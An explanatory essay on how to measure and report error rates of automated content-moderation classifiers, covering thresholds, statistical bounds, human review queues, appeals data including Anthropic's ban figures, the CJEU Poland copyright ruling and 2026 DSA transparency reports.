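The chess player's post scored 0.93, which means odds of abuse of about 13 to 1 in the training set but a real probability of about 1.3 percent. A post would need a score of about 0.9999 to have a 90 percent chance of being abuse. Engineers can correct scores this way before anyone sets a threshold, and a regulator should ask whether they did.

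### Who bears each kind of error

A wrong flag harms the author of a harmless post, and a miss harms the person an abusive post targets. Moving from the looser to the stricter threshold spares about 4,500 authors a day from wrongful removals and leaves 200 more abusive posts online. That is an improvement unless a missed post is more than about 22 times as bad as a wrongful removal. A missed rude remark surely isn't that bad, but a missed credible threat of violence may well be, so the platform has reason to train a separate classifier for threats and give it a looser threshold.

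If the platform still judges a wrongful removal to be nine times as bad as a miss, it should not remove posts automatically at either threshold. If each miss counts as one unit of harm, the stricter threshold causes 300 units from misses and about 4,500 from wrongful removals, while removing nothing would cause 1,000.

The looser threshold's 15 percent precision is indefensible for deciding which posts to remove, but tolerable when the classifier only supplies evidence by choosing which posts people review. A reviewer finds one violation in every six or seven posts it flags, compared with one in every thousand random posts. If a person decides every case and has enough time to do so, a wrong flag takes up ten minutes of the platform's review time and does not affect the author. Reading all 5,895 flags would take 123 reviewers, compared with 25 for the stricter threshold.

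### Proving a rate with a test

The platform can't know the false positive rate without testing it. Suppose reviewers pick 3,000 permitted posts at random, run the classifier on them, and find that it flags none. It would be wrong to report a rate of zero. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ posts is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5 percent of the time is the solution of

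$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or approximately} \quad f = \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a classifier wrongly flags none of 3,000 permitted test posts, the 95 percent upper bound on its false-positive rate is about 0.1 percent. At a million permitted posts a day, that rate would produce about 1,000 wrong flags daily. A single error in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16 percent, or nearly 1,600 wrong flags a day.

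Proving a very low error rate is expensive. To show that the classifier wrongly flags no more than ten posts a day, the platform would need to test it on about 300,000 permitted posts without a single wrong flag. Even at one minute per post, labelling them would take 5,000 hours and cost 150,000 dollars.

The bound also assumes that nobody picked the classifier because of its result on this test. If engineers test 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass the 3,000 posts without an error. Reporting only that version's result would be misleading. Staff should therefore test the final version once, on posts that the engineers have never seen.

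Sampling the flags is far cheaper if the platform only wants to know how many people it wrongly flags. Suppose reviewers read 400 random flags from the looser threshold and find that 60 are harassment. The estimated precision is then 15 percent, give or take 3.5 points, which means between about 4,800 and 5,200 wrong flags a day. The review costs 2,000 dollars.

Finding the misses is the hardest part. At the looser threshold, 100 abusive posts are among the 994,105 that the classifier did not flag, so a random sample of 3,000 would most likely contain none. Finding none would again give an upper bound of 0.1 percent, which allows nearly 1,000 missed posts a day. The platform could then say only that its recall is between 48 and 100 percent. Reviewers can do better by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, and weighting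 the results to correct for it. They should also review posts that users reported, because some abuse scores close to zero.

### When a proven rate stops being true

A low error bound for the whole platform doesn't rule out a very high error rate for one group. If 2 percent of posts are in a particular dialect, a random test of 3,000 posts contains about 60 of them. Finding no errors in those 60 gives an upper bound of 4.9 percent. The platform has about 20,000 permitted posts a day in that dialect, so the test can't rule out some 970 wrong flags a day among them. Almost all of the 1,000 wrong flags that the overall bound allows could therefore be on posts in that dialect. To give each of ten groups the same assurance as the whole, the platform would have to test 3,000 posts from each.

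A test also measures errors only on posts like those in the sample. Suppose a catchphrase from a new television series sounds like a threat, and 5,000 posts a day begin to quote it. If the classifier flags a fifth of them, it makes 1,000 mistakes a day that no earlier test could have counted. Abusers also keep rewording a threat until it passes, so recall tends to fall after the platform has measured it.

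The platform can watch for such changes by having reviewers read 100 random flags a day. At the stricter threshold about 42 should be wrong, and chance alone would push that above 55 on fewer than one day in a hundred. A rise can mean that the classifier is making more mistakes or that there is less harassment to catch. If harassment halves over a holiday, precision drops from 58 to 41 percent although the classifier makes no more mistakes than before. Before retraining anything, staff should check the total number of wrong flags as well as the percentage.

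All these tests depend on reviewers to decide which posts are harassment under the written ban, so errors in their labels limit what a test can prove. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 500 harmless posts a day, and the reviewers learned the ban from the same guidelines as the annotators who labeled its training data. If the reviewers make the same mistake on half of those posts, the audit will report only 250 mistakes. Some of the reviewers should therefore come from outside the company and work from the published ban.

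### Sending uncertain cases to people

A classifier doesn't have to decide every case. The platform can set two thresholds, so that the software removes posts that score above the upper one, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. Engineers call this abstention. For example, a very strict upper threshold might catch only 40 percent of harassment and wrongly flag one permitted post in 100,000.

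| Score | Posts a day | Violations among them | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the upper threshold | 410 | 400 | The software removes them |
| Between the two | 5,485 | 500 | A person reads the thread and decides |
| Below the lower threshold | 994,105 | 100 | They stay up unless somebody reports them |

Now 98 percent of the automatic removals are correct, which satisfies the nine-to-one judgment about harm. If the reviewers are always right, the platform still catches 900 abusive posts and wrongly removes ten harmless ones instead of 4,995.

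The saving in labour is small, because the middle group would still need 114 reviewers, only nine fewer than if people read every flag. Whether to automate the top group depends on how the cost of preventing a wrongful removal compares with the harm the removal would do. Having people read those 410 posts would cost about 2,050 dollars a day and prevent ten wrongful removals, at 205 dollars each. Reading the 1,200 flags from the earlier, stricter threshold would cost 6,000 dollars and prevent 500, at 12 dollars each. If a wrongful removal does 20 dollars' worth of harm, people should read the 1,200 but not the 410. If the penalty is closing an account that someone relies on for income, and a mistake does at least 250 dollars' worth of harm, people should read the 410 too.

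Abstention has its own drawbacks for users. While a post waits for review, the platform must either leave it visible to the person it may threaten or hide it from the author's friends. A sensible default is to hide the posts with the highest scores and leave the others up. The platform should also check whose posts wait longest, because a classifier that has low confidence on one dialect will send its speakers' posts to the queue far more often than other users' posts.

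The method works only if the model's uncertainty reflects how likely it is to be wrong, so the platform should also have people review the posts on which retrained copies of the model disagree.

### What appeals can reveal

Appeals look like a free source of error rates, since the users do the searching. Anthropic publishes the relevant counts for Claude.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
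|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

A defender of the latest figures would cite 0.37 percent, and a critic would cite 10.6 percent. Each figure equals the share of bans that were wrong only if we make a particular assumption about who appeals. If a share $a$ of wrongly banned users appeal, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the number of wrong bans is $42{,}000/a$.

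| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrong bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 20% | 210,000 | 1.8% |
| 3.5%, the same as all banned users | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The 0.37 percent figure is correct only if every wrongly banned person appealed, which is very unlikely because many of them could switch to another company's model. The 10.6 percent figure is correct only if wrongly banned people were no more likely to appeal than fraudsters. People who believe they did nothing wrong probably appeal more often, so the true rate may well be between the two figures. Neither figure is a firm limit, because reviewers may uphold wrong bans or lift correct ones, and some appeals from June were probably still undecided when the period ended.

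The figures also reveal little about classifiers in particular, because the published totals don't separate the reasons for bans. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company detects violations with hash matching for child sexual abuse material and with classifiers, which are Claude models that it has prompted or specially trained for the purpose. But Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists bans for breaking the terms of service and for creating an account from an unsupported location. A traveller who gets an account back by showing where they live has corrected a mistake about location.

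Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. These increases could be explained by Anthropic making more mistakes per ban, its reviewers becoming more willing to admit mistakes, or a change in the mix of reasons for bans. Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that numbers of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate. An operator could resolve most of the uncertainty by reviewing a random sample of 400 bans that nobody appealed.

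The false positive rate is the share of innocent users who get banned, so calculating it requires knowing how many innocent users were not banned. Without that number, even a perfect count of wrong bans would give only the precision, which is the share of bans that were correct.

### Filters that cannot tell lawful from unlawful

European courts have said which kind of error matters most, but not how much of it is too much. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes services that share users' uploads liable for copyrighted works in those uploads unless, among other things, they make their best efforts to block works that copyright owners have identified. Large services can do this only with automatic filters. Poland asked the CJEU to annul the relevant provisions, arguing that filters would also block lawful uploads such as parodies.

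In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU dismissed Poland's challenge to the copyright directive only because the directive limits what filters may do. The court repeated its earlier position that a filter which might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression. It also noted that services owe copyright owners their best efforts but owe users a specific result, that lawful uploads stay available. Where the two duties conflict, the directive therefore treats blocking a parody as a worse error than missing an infringement.

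Wolters Kluwer's *The meaning of additional in the Poland ruling*, a legal commentary, interprets the CJEU's judgment as allowing a filter only if it doesn't block lawful uploads. No real filter could meet that test if it required zero mistakes. The court evidently expected some mistakes, since it described complaints and human review as further protection for users when a service wrongly blocks their lawful uploads. Because it called these safeguards additional, an appeals system can't make up for a filter that fails the test.

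The judgment gives no figure for "adequately" and doesn't specify whether to measure the share of lawful posts that are blocked or the share of blocked posts that are lawful. The choice matters because, at the looser threshold, the harassment classifier leaves 99.5 percent of permitted posts alone, but 85 percent of the posts it removes are permitted. A regulator should ask for both numbers, and it would be hard to call a filter adequate if most of what it blocks is lawful.

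The court also held that services can't be required to block content if they would have to assess its lawfulness independently. This is close to a legal argument for abstention, because it limits compulsory filtering to clear cases. The ruling concerns filtering that the law requires, so it mostly doesn't cover a harassment ban. According to the European Commission, 99 percent of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms, not the law. A platform that bans more speech than the law does can still use the court's reasoning as a benchmark by substituting its published ban for the law.

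### Error rates in the 2026 transparency reports

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires online services, except most small ones, to publish indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set a template for this, with fields for accuracy, precision and recall and separate rows for each moderation system. The largest platforms first had to use it for the second half of 2025, in reports due by the end of February 2026.

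Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results for the eight largest social networks. Most of the figures look excellent, but they are hard to compare, because the platforms seem to have tested their systems on very different mixtures of content. If a platform calculated accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $r$ on a single set of cases, the share of violations in that set must have been

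$$v = \frac{1-A}{(1-r) + r\,\dfrac{1-P}{P}}.$$

The last column below applies this formula to the published figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | Roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About three quarters |
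| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About three quarters |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | More than 100%, which is impossible |

Far fewer than 96 percent of ordinary uploads are violations, so TikTok probably tested on content it already suspected or had already removed. On such a set, a program that removed everything would reach a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 100. TikTok's recall is therefore weak evidence of how much it misses among all uploads. Its precision may still be sound, if the test cases included a fair sample of its real removals, but even then the number of mistakes is large. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. If 2.4 percent of those automatic removals were wrong, as in the previous half-year, TikTok made about 2.3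 million mistakes, or 13,000 a day.

Facebook's recall of 52 percent may be much lower than TikTok's only because Facebook tested on content in which violations are about as rare as they are in reality. A regulator who ranked platforms by recall might therefore punish the one that measured it properly. YouTube's systems are 98.9 percent accurate but catch only about one violation in 670. Both figures can be true because violations are so rare that even a classifier that flags nothing can be 99.9 percent accurate.

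Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of decisions. They may be averages over several systems or countries, each with a different mixture, in which case they don't describe any one of them.

The template's numerical fields for automated moderation don't include the size of the test, the share of violations in it or an upper bound on the error. Without the size, readers can't tell whether a rate rests on 300 cases or 300,000. Regulators could ask for these numbers, along with who labelled the cases, in the column the template already provides for explanations.

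The Act also requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, which would expose some of the failures that an average hides. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of its content. Country figures are a poor substitute because they combine a large majority language with the minority languages on which a classifier has been trained least.

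Some platforms' reports also contradict the individual statements of reasons they send to the Commission's database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements as fully automated. YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other actions it took on its own initiative against users' content under its terms, but the database holds about 170,000. Estimating how many people were wronged requires multiplying the error rate by the number of automated decisions, and for these platforms that number is in doubt.

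Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every report against the template before publication. The check could include the arithmetic above, which would have flagged Snapchat's figures as needing an explanation.
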